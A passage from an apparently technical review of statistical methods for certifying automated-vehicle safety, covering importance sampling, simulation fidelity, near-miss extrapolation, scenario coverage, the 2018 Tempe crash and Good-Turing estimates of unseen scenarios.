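*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) limits the weights by mixing two sources of test cases. A share $\alpha$ comes from the region where failures are suspected, and the rest comes from the operational profile, so no weight can exceed $W = 1/(1-\alpha)$. The van example uses such a mixture, with $\alpha$ of about 0.495 and a largest weight of 1.98.

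Weighted results are no longer simple passes and failures, so the usual binomial bound does not apply. Dietrich and colleagues derive a replacement. With confidence $1-\beta$,

$$p \le \bar{Z} + \sqrt{\frac{2\hat{V}\ln(2/\beta)}{N}} + \frac{7W\ln(2/\beta)}{3(N-1)},$$

where $\bar{Z}$ is the average of the weighted results and $\hat{V}$ is their variance.

This guarantee makes the upper bound loose when runs are few. After 1,000 targeted runs of the van scenario with 50 collisions in close encounters, the 95 per cent upper bound is 1.8 per cent, nearly all of it from the last term. An ordinary sample of 1,000 runs with one collision would give a bound of 0.47 per cent. The two methods give about the same bound at a little over 100,000 runs. At a million runs, the targeted bound is typically 0.003 percentage points above the true value and the ordinary bound 0.005.

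Dietrich and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car braking behind another. They started from a set of speeds and distances that would be safe if the car could brake at 8 metres per second squared, then simulated a car that braked at only 3. About 0.85 per cent of the starting points led to a collision. The error of the targeted bound was almost inversely proportional to the number of runs, while the error of the ordinary bound was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of that number.

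The gain was smaller for a simulated quadrotor drone with a failure probability of about 1.37 per cent. After a million runs, the targeted bound was 1.38 per cent, compared with 1.43 per cent for the ordinary one. Some failures fell outside the region the researchers had identified as dangerous, but the runs from the ordinary profile still covered them.

### Finding the dangerous cases

In the van example, the testers knew which encounters were dangerous, but testers rarely know this when a collision depends on a sequence of small sensor errors. Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, trained a diffusion model to find such sequences. This type of network turns random noise into realistic samples in many small steps.

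Their simulated car crosses a junction while another vehicle approaches from one of four directions. It observes the other vehicle 23 times, each time with random errors in position and speed. The model generates sequences of errors, and the simulator calculates how close the vehicles come. The researchers then retrain the model on roughly the most dangerous tenth of the sequences and repeat the process.

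For comparison, ordinary simulations ran on a computer cluster for three weeks. With the other vehicle approaching from the south, 707 million runs produced 1,028 collisions, or about 1.5 per million. After the diffusion model had trained for 16 hours on one graphics card, 21 per cent of its proposals for that direction caused a collision. The cross-entropy method, an older technique that fits a bell-shaped distribution to the failures, found none. For the other three directions, between 0.5 and 1.6 per cent of the diffusion model's proposals caused a collision.

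The 21 per cent measures how efficiently the model searches, not risk. Estimating a failure probability from the proposals would require weighting each one. The researchers instead took their failure rates from the ordinary simulations. They also scored how much of the variety of known collisions the model reproduced. The score was between 0.78 and 0.90 out of 1 for three directions but only 0.43 for the west. They could detect this gap because they had already found more than 1,000 collisions from the west by ordinary simulation, a list that testers of a safer car would not have.

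Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, applied a similar diffusion method to the software of a commercial self-driving truck. In the scenario, a vehicle cuts in front of the truck while the truck misjudges its position. Ordinary simulation produced no collisions in 2,000 runs, while the diffusion method produced nine in 300. In four of the nine, the truck could not physically have braked in time, and the other five resulted from errors by its planning software. A reinforcement learning method caused collisions in 95 per cent of its runs, but with less likely sensor errors and less variety.

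Developers can use these collisions to find faults, but estimating risk from them is harder because Warner and colleagues based the sensor errors on an accuracy requirement rather than measurements from a real sensor. The errors also affect only the perceived position of the other vehicle, so the tests don't cover cases where the sensor fails to detect the vehicle.

### Errors that more runs do not reduce

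Importance sampling relies on the assumed operational profile. Suppose close encounters make up 3 per cent of the total rather than the assumed 1 per cent. The car's true failure probability is then 0.30 per cent, but the weighted estimate still converges to 0.101 per cent. After 100,000 runs, its standard error is only 0.002 percentage points, so the testers would be very confident in an estimate that is a third of the true value.

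An inaccurate simulator has the same effect. If the simulated road has too much grip, and the car therefore hits the pedestrian in 1 in 20 close encounters instead of the real 1 in 10, the estimate settles at about half the true value.

He, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, separate these errors in a bound on the real failure probability:

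$$p_{\text{real}} \le \hat{p}_{\text{sim}} + E_{\text{sampling}} + E_{\text{system}} + E_{\text{environment}}.$$

The sampling error is the difference between the share of runs that fail and the failure probability inside the simulator. The system error comes from differences between the simulated car and the real one, and the environment error from differences between the simulated surroundings and the real ones. All three are epistemic, but more runs reduce only the sampling error. He and colleagues say that the other two are hard to calculate, partly because testers have limited information about the real system.

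A simulator can produce convincing camera images and still give the wrong number of collisions, but studies of the gap between simulators and reality seldom measure crashes. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) reviews 235 studies, of which 132 compared matching simulated and real tests. Most measured things like image quality, object detection or speed, and only 26 measured crash rates.

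One remedy is to run some scenarios both on the road and in the simulator. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, use the differences between these paired results to correct the average from a much larger set of simulations. If there are $n$ pairs and $k$ extra simulations, and the real and simulated results have correlation $\rho$, the variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(F)}{n}\left(1-\frac{k}{k+n}\,\rho^2\right),$$

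where $F$ is the real result of one test. With a correlation of 0.9 and a very large number of simulations, testers need about a fifth as many road tests as they would without the simulator. With a correlation of 0.5, they need three quarters as many. A poor simulator saves little work but does not bias the result.

The method suits quantities that vary from test to test, such as the smallest gap between two vehicles. It helps much less with collisions that happen once in a million encounters, because a few hundred pairs will almost certainly include no collisions. Luo and colleagues say that measuring such rare events is critical but leave it outside the scope of their work.

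### Comparing simulated and real risk

Zhao and colleagues propose judging a simulator by whether it leads to the same risk estimate as road tests. Let $\hat\theta_s$ and $\hat\theta_r$ be the failure probabilities per scenario estimated from simulation and from the road. The simulator has "risk estimation fidelity" at tolerance $\epsilon$ and confidence $1-\alpha$ if

$$P\big(|\hat\theta_s - \hat\theta_r| \le \epsilon\big) \ge 1-\alpha.$$

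In their invented example, a failure is a near miss. The car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4 per cent) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25 per cent). The tolerance is 2 percentage points, and the testers want 95 per cent confidence. They reach only 83 per cent, and doubling the number of simulations raises this only to 91 per cent. The improved simulator they try next gives 58 near misses in 2,000 runs and just passes.

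The testers next run 50,000 simulations and find a near-miss rate of 2.83 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from about 2.7 to 3.0 per cent. To allow for the simulator's possible error, they widen this interval by the tolerance on both sides, which gives a 90 per cent interval for the real car from 0.7 to 5.0 per cent.

By the same normal approximation, the 500 road tests alone give a 90 per cent interval from 2.1 to 4.7 per cent. The simulations therefore add nothing in this example, because the tolerance is nearly as large as the risk. A tighter tolerance would help, but the testers would need more road tests to confirm it. For crashes that happen once in a million scenarios, the tolerance would have to be less than one in a million, and checking it would take about as much road testing as measuring the crash rate directly. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their approximation fails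 for very rare events. They also suggest treating hazards that the simulator misses differently from false alarms, because missed hazards are worse.

### From near misses to crashes

Testers can try to infer the crash rate from near misses, which are far more common than crashes. They use extreme value theory, which hydrologists also use to estimate floods larger than any on record. For each encounter, they record the smallest time to collision, the time left before impact if neither party changed speed or direction. A value of zero means a crash occurred.

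The testers choose a threshold $u$, such as 1.4 seconds, and fit a curve called the generalised Pareto distribution to the amounts by which encounters fall below it. The curve has a scale $\sigma$ and a shape $\xi$. The chance that an encounter below the threshold is a crash is then

$$P(\text{crash}) = \left(1+\frac{\xi u}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}.$$

If $\xi$ is negative, the curve ends at a finite point. If it ends before it reaches a crash, the estimated probability is zero.

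In *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026) fitted this curve to simulated traffic at five junctions in Leeds. At one junction, the threshold was 1.4 seconds, the scale 0.41 and the shape −0.28, which gives a crash probability of about 14 in a million. Changing the shape to −0.25 would raise the probability to about 460 in a million, and changing it to −0.30 would reduce it to zero. Errors of this size are easy to make because the shape describes the part of the distribution where data are scarcest. *Bayesian hierarchical non-stationary hybrid modeling for threshold estimation in peak over threshold* (2025) warns that a subjective choice of threshold can also bias the result.

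Liu and colleagues compared two simulators of human traffic, one using fixed driving rules with default settings and the other using a machine learning model trained on more than 1,000 hours of real traffic. They simulated one hour at each junction five times and compared the predictions with police records of between 0.33 and 2.67 crashes a year.

When the researchers fitted a separate curve to each simulated hour from the learned model, the averaged predictions fell within the 95 per cent interval for the actual crash rate at all five junctions. The intervals were wide, however, and only three of the five predictions fell within them when the researchers pooled the five hours before fitting the curve. The rule-based simulator gave only zeros or invalid results. Counting the learned model's own simulated crashes was worse still, giving 47,304 crashes a year at the junction that actually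 had 2.67, and none at some others. The learned model's training data contained many near misses but few or no crashes.

Researchers have begun to apply the method to data from automated vehicles. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) describes how Anis and colleagues used near misses recorded by these vehicles' sensors to estimate crash risk in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles.

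The extrapolation assumes that crashes are more extreme versions of near misses. *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018) says the process must be smooth enough to extend to unobserved levels. The assumption is plausible for drivers who brake slightly too late, but a car that fails to detect a pedestrian may not brake at all. Suppose a car stops with two seconds to spare for every pedestrian it detects, but fails to detect one in 100,000. No number of recorded encounters with detected pedestrians would reveal that failure.

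### Selected scenarios or ordinary miles

Testing also helps developers find and repair faults. For this purpose, the car industry largely prefers selected scenarios to long test drives because it expects them to reveal more faults per test. Zhao and colleagues argue that testers who work this way have no sound rule for when to stop and no estimate of the residual risk. Testers can divide the parameter ranges into cells and test every cell, but the division is arbitrary, and covering every cell does not give a failure probability.

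To get one, Zhao and colleagues add up the failure probabilities of the logical scenarios, weighted by how often each occurs in the operational profile. They then adapt a model from software testing to compare the two approaches. Suppose a car has one fault, which causes a failure with probability $q$ per ordinary scenario. If a test reveals the fault, the developers repair it perfectly. After $t$ tests that follow the operational profile, the expected failure probability is

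$$q(1-q)^t.$$

With selected scenarios, let $t_i$ be the number of tests of logical scenario $i$, and $d_i$ the chance that one such test reveals the fault. The expected failure probability is then

$$q\prod_i (1-d_i)^{t_i}.$$

For example, a fault might occur in only one of ten logical scenarios and cause a failure in 1 out of 100 tests of that scenario. The testers can run 1,000 tests, with each scenario tested in proportion to how often it occurs in ordinary driving, or they can run 100 tests of each scenario.

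| Faulty scenario's share of ordinary driving | Chance that ordinary tests miss the fault | Chance that selected tests miss it | Expected failure probability after ordinary tests | After selected tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.009% | 0.004% |
| 50% | 0.7% | 37% | 0.003% | 0.18% |

Selected tests, divided equally among scenarios, work better than ordinary miles only if the faulty scenario makes up less than a tenth of driving. In this illustration, selected tests lose far more when the faulty scenario is common than they gain when it is rare, because a fault in a common scenario causes many more failures. If the fault can appear in every scenario, selected tests are better only if each is more likely to reveal it than an ordinary encounter is.

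### Ten ways to shorten road testing

Betschinske and colleagues assessed ten ways to reduce the road testing needed under ISO 21448 and found that none could fully replace it. They describe their ratings as subjective, but they identify a specific difficulty with each approach:

| Approach | How it could reduce road testing | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting harm into steps | Allows for unwarranted braking that harms nobody | The steps may depend on one another |
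| Splitting a hazard into trigger and response | Uses different data for each part | Older data may not suit the new system |
| Redundancy | Sets a less strict target for each independent channel | Channels may share faults |
| Lower confidence | Nearly halves the distance if 80% replaces 95% | Tolerates more doubt about safety |
| Sequential testing | Lets testers check the results as they arrive | The guarantee depends on well-chosen hypotheses |
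| Bayesian statistics | Uses prior knowledge | No standard way to choose the prior |
| Demanding routes | Concentrates driving where failures are likely | No published method for correcting the bias |
| Extreme-value analysis | Extrapolates from near misses | Results depend on how testers measure a near miss |
| Virtual road tests | Replays recorded drives through new software | Recordings may not match new sensors |
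| Scenario-based testing | Replaces miles with selected scenarios | No agreed level of sufficient coverage |

**Trigger and response.** An emergency braking system brakes without reason only if it first predicts a collision that would not have happened. The rate of unwarranted braking is therefore the rate of false predictions (the trigger) multiplied by the share of them that lead to braking (the response):

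$$E[\text{braking}] = E[\text{false predictions}] \times P(\text{braking} \mid \text{false prediction}).$$

Suppose the limit is one unwarranted braking per million kilometres. Showing directly that a car meets it would take 3 million kilometres of driving without such an event. Instead, the testers replay recordings of 10,000 false predictions from earlier cars through the new software, and it never brakes. With 97.5 per cent confidence, at most 1 in about 2,700 false predictions leads to braking. The new car can therefore make one false prediction every 369 kilometres and still meet the limit. A drive of 5,000 kilometres with no more than six false predictions would show that the car stays within that rate, again with 97.5 per cent confidence. The two error allowances of 2.5 per cent add up to 5 per cent, so the combined claim has 95 per cent confidence.

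The new car drives 600 times less because some of the evidence comes from recordings of earlier cars. If those cars made one false prediction every 1,000 kilometres, the recordings represent 10 million kilometres of driving. If the testers took both parts from one new drive, they would need about 3.8 million kilometres, a quarter more than the direct test, because each part needs its own error allowance. The saving therefore depends on whether the old recordings are valid for the new car. Betschinske and colleagues say that testers would have to show that both data sets contain the same mix of false predictions, and they know of no established way to correct the result if the mixes differ.

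**Sequential testing.** Unlike the fixed tests described earlier, a sequential test compares two hypotheses throughout the drive. Let $\lambda_0$ be the highest acceptable failure rate and $\lambda_1$ a lower rate that a good system should achieve. After a distance $d$ with $k$ failures, the likelihood ratio is

$$L = \left(\frac{\lambda_1}{\lambda_0}\right)^{k} e^{(\lambda_0-\lambda_1)d}.$$

Suppose the limit is one failure per million kilometres and a good system fails a tenth as often. Every million kilometres without a failure multiplies $L$ by about 2.5, and every failure divides it by 10. If the system passes when $L$ reaches 20, an unacceptable system has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever passing. If the system is rejected when $L$ drops to one fifth, a good system has at most a 20 per cent chance of being rejected.

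| Failures so far | Fixed test planned for that number (million km) | Sequential test passes at (million km) | Sequential test fails if the latest failure comes before (million km) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.33 | – |
| 1 | 4.74 | 5.89 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 6.30 | 8.45 | 3.33 |

The sequential test needs more driving for any given number of failures, but testers don't have to guess that number in advance, which Betschinske and colleagues consider its main advantage. They also criticise an earlier proposal in which one of the two hypotheses was that the system is worse than the acceptable limit. That version needs less driving, but it doesn't keep an unacceptable system's chance of passing below the stated level.

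A sequential test can continue after a failure only if the developers do not change the software to repair the fault.

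## Why might a scenario never be completely characterised?

Testers have not agreed how much scenario coverage is enough, partly because nobody can say what complete coverage of a scenario would include. To characterise the van scenario completely, they would need to know every variable that affects the outcome, how often each combination of values occurs, and what the car does in each combination. The failure probability depends on all of this:

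$$p = \int Q(x)\, f(x)\, dx.$$

Here $x$ is the list of variables, $Q(x)$ is their joint distribution on the road, and $f(x)$ is the chance that the car fails when the variables have the values $x$.

The logical scenario for the van has four variables: the car's speed, the distance, the walking speed and the light. It leaves out the pedestrian's clothing and the wetness of the road. The distribution of the variables may also be incomplete, because the testers may know how often it is dark and how often people hurry, but not how often people hurry in the dark. If they run the car at distances of 18 and 20 metres, they still have to infer what it would do at 19.

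Even the word "pedestrian" is hard to define exactly. Burton (2023), in *Addressing Uncertainty in the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning*, asks whether people agree on what counts as one, and argues that developers can define the term only qualitatively and may miss characteristics that matter. Burton also describes a "specification paradox", in which developers use machine learning because they can't write down rules for recognising a person, but must then describe a person to state the conditions under which the software is safe. One way to reduce the problem is to require a car to detect every obstacle, human or not.

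### Combinations multiply

A scenario described by ten variables with ten levels each has ten billion combinations. A simulator that ran one combination per second would need about 317 years to run them all, although a thousand simulators could finish in about four months. With twenty variables, a thousand simulators would need about three billion years.

Ten levels are also coarse, since they divide speeds from 20 to 50 km/h into steps of 3 km/h. *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (2022) treats the parameters as continuous and defines the volume of a scenario space as the product of their ranges, multiplied by the number of combinations of any discrete options. Coverage is the share of this volume that the testers have verified. A single test is a point and has no volume, so coverage stays at zero unless the testers can argue that a result holds for nearby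 points too.

Volume is also a poor guide to risk. In the van scenario, light levels from 1 to 10 lux make up only 0.09 per cent of the range but include dimly lit streets at night, so a test programme could verify 99.9 per cent of the volume without covering those streets.

The joint distribution is even harder to learn. Describing ten variables with ten levels each takes 90 probabilities if they are treated separately, but ten billion minus one if they are treated jointly. Even if Waymo's vehicles had encountered one van in each of the 271 million miles it reports, the record would include at most 2.7 per cent of the combinations.

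Knowing the distribution of each condition separately is not enough to determine how often the conditions occur together. Suppose 10 per cent of encounters happen in the dark and 10 per cent on wet roads, and the car always fails when it is both dark and wet, and never otherwise. If darkness and wet roads are independent, the failure probability is 1 per cent. If they always coincide, it is 10 per cent, and if they never do, it is zero.

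### Missing variables look like chance

Suppose the car hits the dummy whenever the van is parked at an angle that reflects the radar signal away. The testers run one concrete scenario 1,000 times without recording the angle, and the van happens to be parked that way in 20 runs. The failures look random, so the testers record a failure probability of 2 per cent. On a street where a fifth of vans are parked at that angle, the car would fail in 20 per cent of encounters.

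Adding the angle to the list solves the problem for this car, but *On the validation of complex systems operating in open contexts* (Poddey, Brade and colleagues, 2019) points out that the relevant variables depend on the system. Metal structures matter for a car with radar, while heat may not matter until someone fits a thermal sensor. A list that was complete for one car can therefore be incomplete for a later model with different sensors.

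### Other road users react

The distribution $Q$ also depends on the car under test. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a car turning left across traffic. Waiting, creeping forward and accelerating each change how other people respond, what the car's sensors can detect and how much room it has to recover from a mistake. Recordings show only how people responded to what the driver did.

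Better software can therefore change its own test conditions. In the last section's example, 1 per cent of van encounters were close, the car hit the pedestrian in a tenth of these, and the overall failure probability was 0.101 per cent. Suppose an update halves the collision probability in close encounters, but pedestrians learn that the car usually stops, so they step out close to it three times as often. The failure probability then rises to 0.151 per cent. Replaying the old encounters through the new software would have predicted a fall to about half the original figure.

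Reactions also make it hard to decide where a scenario ends. Ma and colleagues give the example of a slightly assertive merge that causes no collision but sets off a chain of sudden braking further back. If the scenario ends when the car has merged, the testers record a pass without counting the braking.

### Conditions change

A description that was complete at release would not stay complete. Poddey and colleagues call public roads an "open context", where infinitely many interactions are possible and new ones can appear after release. A list of road users drawn up in 2015 could easily have left out rental electric scooters, which spread through many cities a few years later.

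For this reason, Poddey and colleagues want developers to write down the assumptions behind a design and monitor them in use. For instance, if the design assumes that nothing on a pavement moves faster than 15 km/h, the fleet can report every object that does. But developers can monitor only the assumptions they know they have made.

### Events on nobody's list

In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. Fortune (2019) quotes the investigators' finding that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The full report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) specifies that the software assigned no goal to pedestrians who were away from a crosswalk. It could still predict from someone's movement that they would cross if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian, but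 it never classified this woman as one.

Every driver knows that people cross roads outside crosswalks, but the software's model left this out. Tests can easily have the same gap. If testers also assume that people cross only at crosswalks, they will write scenarios that the car passes. Poddey and colleagues call this a misleading argument and consider it worse than missing evidence, because the tests seem to support a false claim.

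Checking coverage against a list does not reveal what the list omits. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) describes a method that tags recorded scenarios and estimates how well they cover the operational design domain. Experts choose the tags, and the method cannot detect a kind of scenario that no tag describes.

### Is this a third kind of uncertainty?

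Gansch and Adee (2020), in *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties*, add a category for such omissions called ontological uncertainty, which they define as complete ignorance in the model of a relevant aspect of the system. In their example, a universe seems to contain only two planets, and the ontological uncertainty is the possibility of a third. The two planets then start to move in a way that neither past observations nor Newton's equations for two bodies can explain, because a third planet does exist.

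The argument for treating this as a separate kind of uncertainty is that data alone may never reduce it. Under Bayes' theorem, a possibility with a prior probability of zero keeps that probability whatever data are collected. If there are three planets but an astronomer's model allows only two, years of sightings can make the estimates more precise, but the model will stay wrong until someone considers a third planet.

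On the other hand, epistemic uncertainty includes anything that a better model could reduce, and adding a third planet improves the model. Ma and colleagues use the term "structural epistemic uncertainty" for the same problem, a missing variable or relation that recalibrating probabilities cannot repair. Burton treats ignorance as the far end of a scale of uncertainty. Gansch and Adee themselves say that the boundary with epistemic uncertainty is blurred, and suggest surprise as an informal test.

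In Gansch and Adee's worked example, a camera system recognises only cars and pedestrians. They assume that 60 per cent of objects are cars, 30 per cent are pedestrians and 10 per cent are "unknown", and that the system reports nothing for 4.5 per cent of cars and pedestrians and for 70 per cent of unknown objects. Unknown objects then account for 63 per cent of everything the system misses. The numbers are invented, but a developer could estimate the 10 per cent by counting the objects in road recordings that fit neither category. Adding an "unknown" category therefore turns part of the uncertainty about unfamiliar objects into uncertainty about an ordinary parameter. The developer still cannot estimate how the system will respond to a particular type of object that nobody has recorded.

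Ontological uncertainty, like the completeness uncertainty in the NRC's guidance, is therefore best seen as a part of epistemic uncertainty that needs its own remedies. Gansch and Adee recommend studying the domain more thoroughly, extending the model and monitoring the fleet in use. Developers can also restrict the operational design domain so that fewer surprises are possible.

### When a few tests cover every case

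Poddey and colleagues conclude that nobody can describe an open context completely. But some closed domains can be characterised completely, sometimes without testing every case.

Suppose a dummy stands 30 metres ahead of a car on a test track, and only the car's speed varies, from 20 to 50 km/h. Let $g$ be the gap in metres between the stopped car and the dummy. There are infinitely many speeds in the range, but physics limits how much the gap can change between one speed and the next. In general, if $L$ is the greatest possible rate of change, then for any two cases $x$ and $x'$

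$$|g(x)-g(x')| \le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert,$$

where $\lVert x-x'\rVert$ is the distance between them. Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition. If the gap is at least $m$ in every test, and no case in the range is further than $r$ from a tested one, then everywhere in the range

$$g(x) \ge m - Lr.$$

Suppose changing the car's speed by 1 km/h alters the gap by at most 1 metre. The testers run the car at 21, 23, 25, up to 49 km/h, so that every speed from 20 to 50 km/h is within 1 km/h of a tested speed. If the car stops at least 2 metres short in all 15 tests, it will stop at least 1 metre short at every speed in that range.

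Chance variation reduces the margin. If runs at the same speed differ from their average by up to 0.3 metres, the testers have to subtract 0.3 metres twice, because the recorded gap may have been above average and the next may be below it. This leaves a guaranteed gap of 0.4 metres. If the variation has no limit, the testers cannot give an absolute guarantee.

The argument doesn't require information about how often each speed occurs, but it does require a complete list of variables, and the number of grid points to test grows exponentially with the length of that list. Two variables at 15 values each give 225 points, and ten give 577 billion. Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026) note this growth in their survey of such guarantees, *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*, and consider the approach suitable mainly for simulators.

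Knowing the direction of an effect can eliminate most of the tests. If a higher speed always means a smaller gap, one test at 50 km/h covers the whole speed range. If all ten variables have a known worse direction, a single test with every variable at its worst value could replace the 577 billion tests. Samari and colleagues report that, for some systems, such an ordering removes the need for a bound on the rate of change.

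The guarantee holds only if the value used for $L$ is large enough. *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (2025) uses the same inequality to tune a vehicle's controller safely, and suggests estimating $L$ from simulations or by analysing how sensitive the output is to each input. But there may be steeper changes than any the testers have seen. If $L$ were 3 metres per km/h instead of 1, the 15 tests would no longer rule out a collision.

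### Why software breaks the assumption

Many programs have no finite Lipschitz constant $L$. *Robustness analysis of finite precision implementations* (2013) shows how a single "if" statement can cause this. A short program does one calculation if its input is at most 2 and another if it is higher, and the two give different results at 2. A tiny sensor error near 2 can switch the program to the other branch and make its output jump.

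Suppose the car in the track example brakes only if its pedestrian score is at least 0.5, and vibration lowers the score to 0.49 at speeds between 33.9 and 34.1 km/h. The car passes every test at other speeds, including 33 and 35 km/h, but hits the dummy at 34 km/h.

Littlewood and Strigini argue that continuity assumptions cannot be used to validate software. An engineer can load a bridge more heavily than traffic ever will and infer that it can carry lighter loads. Software usually has no equivalent of a heavier load, because its failures come from particular combinations of events rather than from too much stress.

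The Tempe crash shows such jumps in a real car. Whenever the software changed its classification of the woman, it discarded the record of her earlier positions. It then had to predict her path afresh, often without any sign that she was moving. The main changes in the NTSB's timeline were:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
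| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

Between 3.8 and 2.7 seconds before impact, the classification of the woman also switched several times between vehicle and unknown object, although she was walking across the road the whole time.

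The braking rule contained another jump. When the software detected an emergency, it waited one second before braking, partly to avoid reacting to false alarms. It then braked as hard as its limits allowed if that would prevent the collision, and otherwise sounded an alert and slowed the car only gradually. A small difference in distance could therefore determine whether the car stopped completely or crashed at nearly its original speed. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changes, and to brake at the allowed maximum even when this can only reduce the force of a collision. Both changes make the car's response less sensitive to small differences between situations, so tests should also be more informative about the cases that fall between those tested.

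Software does not always react so sharply. *Correctness Attraction* (2016) quotes the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's warning that changing a single bit can have drastic consequences, and reports an experiment that tested it by disturbing ten programs as they ran. The programs often still produced correct output in 2.9 million disturbed runs. This is encouraging about typical behaviour, but the grid argument depends on a limit that holds in every case. The experiment also altered values inside the programs, so it does not directly show how they respond to small changes in their inputs.

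### Sampling without a description

The strongest reply to these obstacles is that testers can measure a scenario's average risk without characterising it. Suppose they take a random sample of 3,000 van encounters from the car's real operation and find no failures. By the rule of three, they can be 95 per cent confident that the failure probability is at most 0.1 per cent. The calculation is the same however many variables affect the outcome.

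With ten variables at ten levels each, 3,000 encounters cover at most 0.00003 per cent of the ten billion combinations. The bound still holds because it limits how often failing combinations occur, not how many exist. The car could fail in half of the combinations and still be safe enough if that half almost never occurs.

A random sample also includes variables that nobody recorded and events that nobody listed, in roughly the proportions in which they occur. It includes the reactions of other road users too, as long as the cars in the sample run the software under test. The price is a weaker kind of guarantee than a grid can give:

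| | Grid with a known rate of change | Random sample from real operation |
|---|---|---|
| List of variables | Must be complete | Not needed |
| Smooth response | Needed | Not needed |
| Number of tests | Grows exponentially with the number of variables | Depends only on the bound and the confidence wanted |
| Result | No failure anywhere in the range | A limit on the average failure probability |

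Poddey and colleagues object that testers cannot show that a sample is representative without knowing which characteristics matter, so they still need the analysis that sampling was supposed to replace. The objection is weaker if testers choose encounters at random from everything the fleet does, because random selection balances unknown characteristics as well as known ones. But testers can sample only from encounters that have already happened. A developer who wants to launch in another city, or with new software, has to argue that the new encounters will resemble the old ones, which does require knowing which characteristics matter.

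**Stable conditions.** Suppose a new kind of encounter, such as riders on a new type of scooter, replaces a share $\delta$ of the old ones at random. If nothing is known about how the car responds to it, the new failure probability is bounded only by

$$p_{\text{new}} \le (1-\delta)\,p_{\text{old}} + \delta.$$

If the old bound was 0.1 per cent and $\delta$ is 1 per cent, the new bound is 1.1 per cent, eleven times as high. To support a claim of one failure in a million encounters while knowing nothing about the new kind, the testers would have to show that it makes up less than a millionth of all encounters.

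Bounding the failure rate at one in a million takes 3 million encounters without a failure. These have to come from real operation, which exposes the public to a car whose safety is still in doubt. The Tempe crash happened on a test drive with a human operator who was supposed to take over in an emergency. She had been looking down and began to steer only 0.02 seconds before the impact.

Even a perfect sample gives only an average failure probability across all encounters. If one kind of encounter makes up a share $s$ of the total, the bound on the overall failure probability, $p_U$, implies only that the failure probability for that kind is at most $p_U/s$. Suppose 1 in 10,000 encounters involves a wheelchair user. After 30,000 encounters without a failure, $p_U$ is also 1 in 10,000, so $p_U/s$ is 1. A car that hit every wheelchair user it met would have a 5 per cent chance of producing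 this record, which is the chance of meeting none in 30,000 encounters.

In 30,000 encounters the testers would expect to meet three wheelchair users. If the car stopped for all three, the upper bound on its failure probability with wheelchair users would be 63 per cent. Reducing that bound to 1 per cent would take about 300 such encounters, or some 3 million encounters of all kinds. The testers could instead stage 300 runs with a dummy in a wheelchair, but they would then have to choose the speeds, distances and light, which again requires a description of the scenario. They also can't stage a case that nobody has thought of, although they can estimate the total probability of such cases from how often new kinds of situation still turn up.

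## How can one estimate what has not been seen?

Suppose a carmaker records 10,000 scenarios on ordinary roads and sorts them into categories, such as "pedestrian steps out from behind a van" and "lorry reverses out of a driveway". Most categories appear many times, but 40 appear exactly once. Other categories occur on the same roads but were never recorded. Their total probability is called the missing mass, and the carmaker can estimate it without knowing what those categories are.

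Alan Turing devised the Good-Turing method during the Second World War while working on the German navy's Enigma codes. As McAllester and Schapire recount in *On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators*, each key included a three-letter sequence that someone picked from a book. People tended to pick the same entries again, such as one at the top of a page where the binding was creased. Turing wanted to know how likely it was that the next sequence had already been used. I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing, published the analysis in 1953.

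### Categories seen once

Let $n$ be the number of recordings and $f_1$ the number of categories seen exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate of the missing mass is

$$\hat{M}_0 = \frac{f_1}{n}.$$

Here the estimate is 40/10,000, or 0.4 per cent, so roughly one in 250 future scenarios should be of a kind not in the recordings.

This works because a recording's category is absent from the other 9,999 only if it is one of the 40 categories seen once. If the recordings arrived in random order, the last one had a 0.4 per cent chance of being in a new category. Strictly, this estimates the missing mass after 9,999 recordings, which on average exceeds the missing mass after 10,000 by at most $1/n$, or 0.01 percentage points.

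The argument depends on the recordings being independent and coming from the conditions in which the car will operate. Suppose two of the carmaker's vehicles drive in convoy and both record every event. Each category then appears at least twice, and the estimate drops to zero even though the second vehicle has added no information.

### How far off the estimate can be

In ordinary cases the estimate is fairly accurate. Ben-Hamou, Boucheron and Ohannessian (2014) derive its typical error in *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts*, using a closely related model where the number of recordings also varies by chance. The error is about $\sqrt{f_1+2f_2}/n$, where $f_2$ is the number of categories seen exactly twice. If $f_2 = 20$, it is about 0.09 percentage points.

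A guarantee that holds for every possible distribution is much looser. McAllester and Schapire prove that, with confidence $1-\delta$,

$$M_0 \le \frac{f_1}{n} + \left(2\sqrt{2}+\sqrt{3}\right)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(3/\delta)}{n}}.$$

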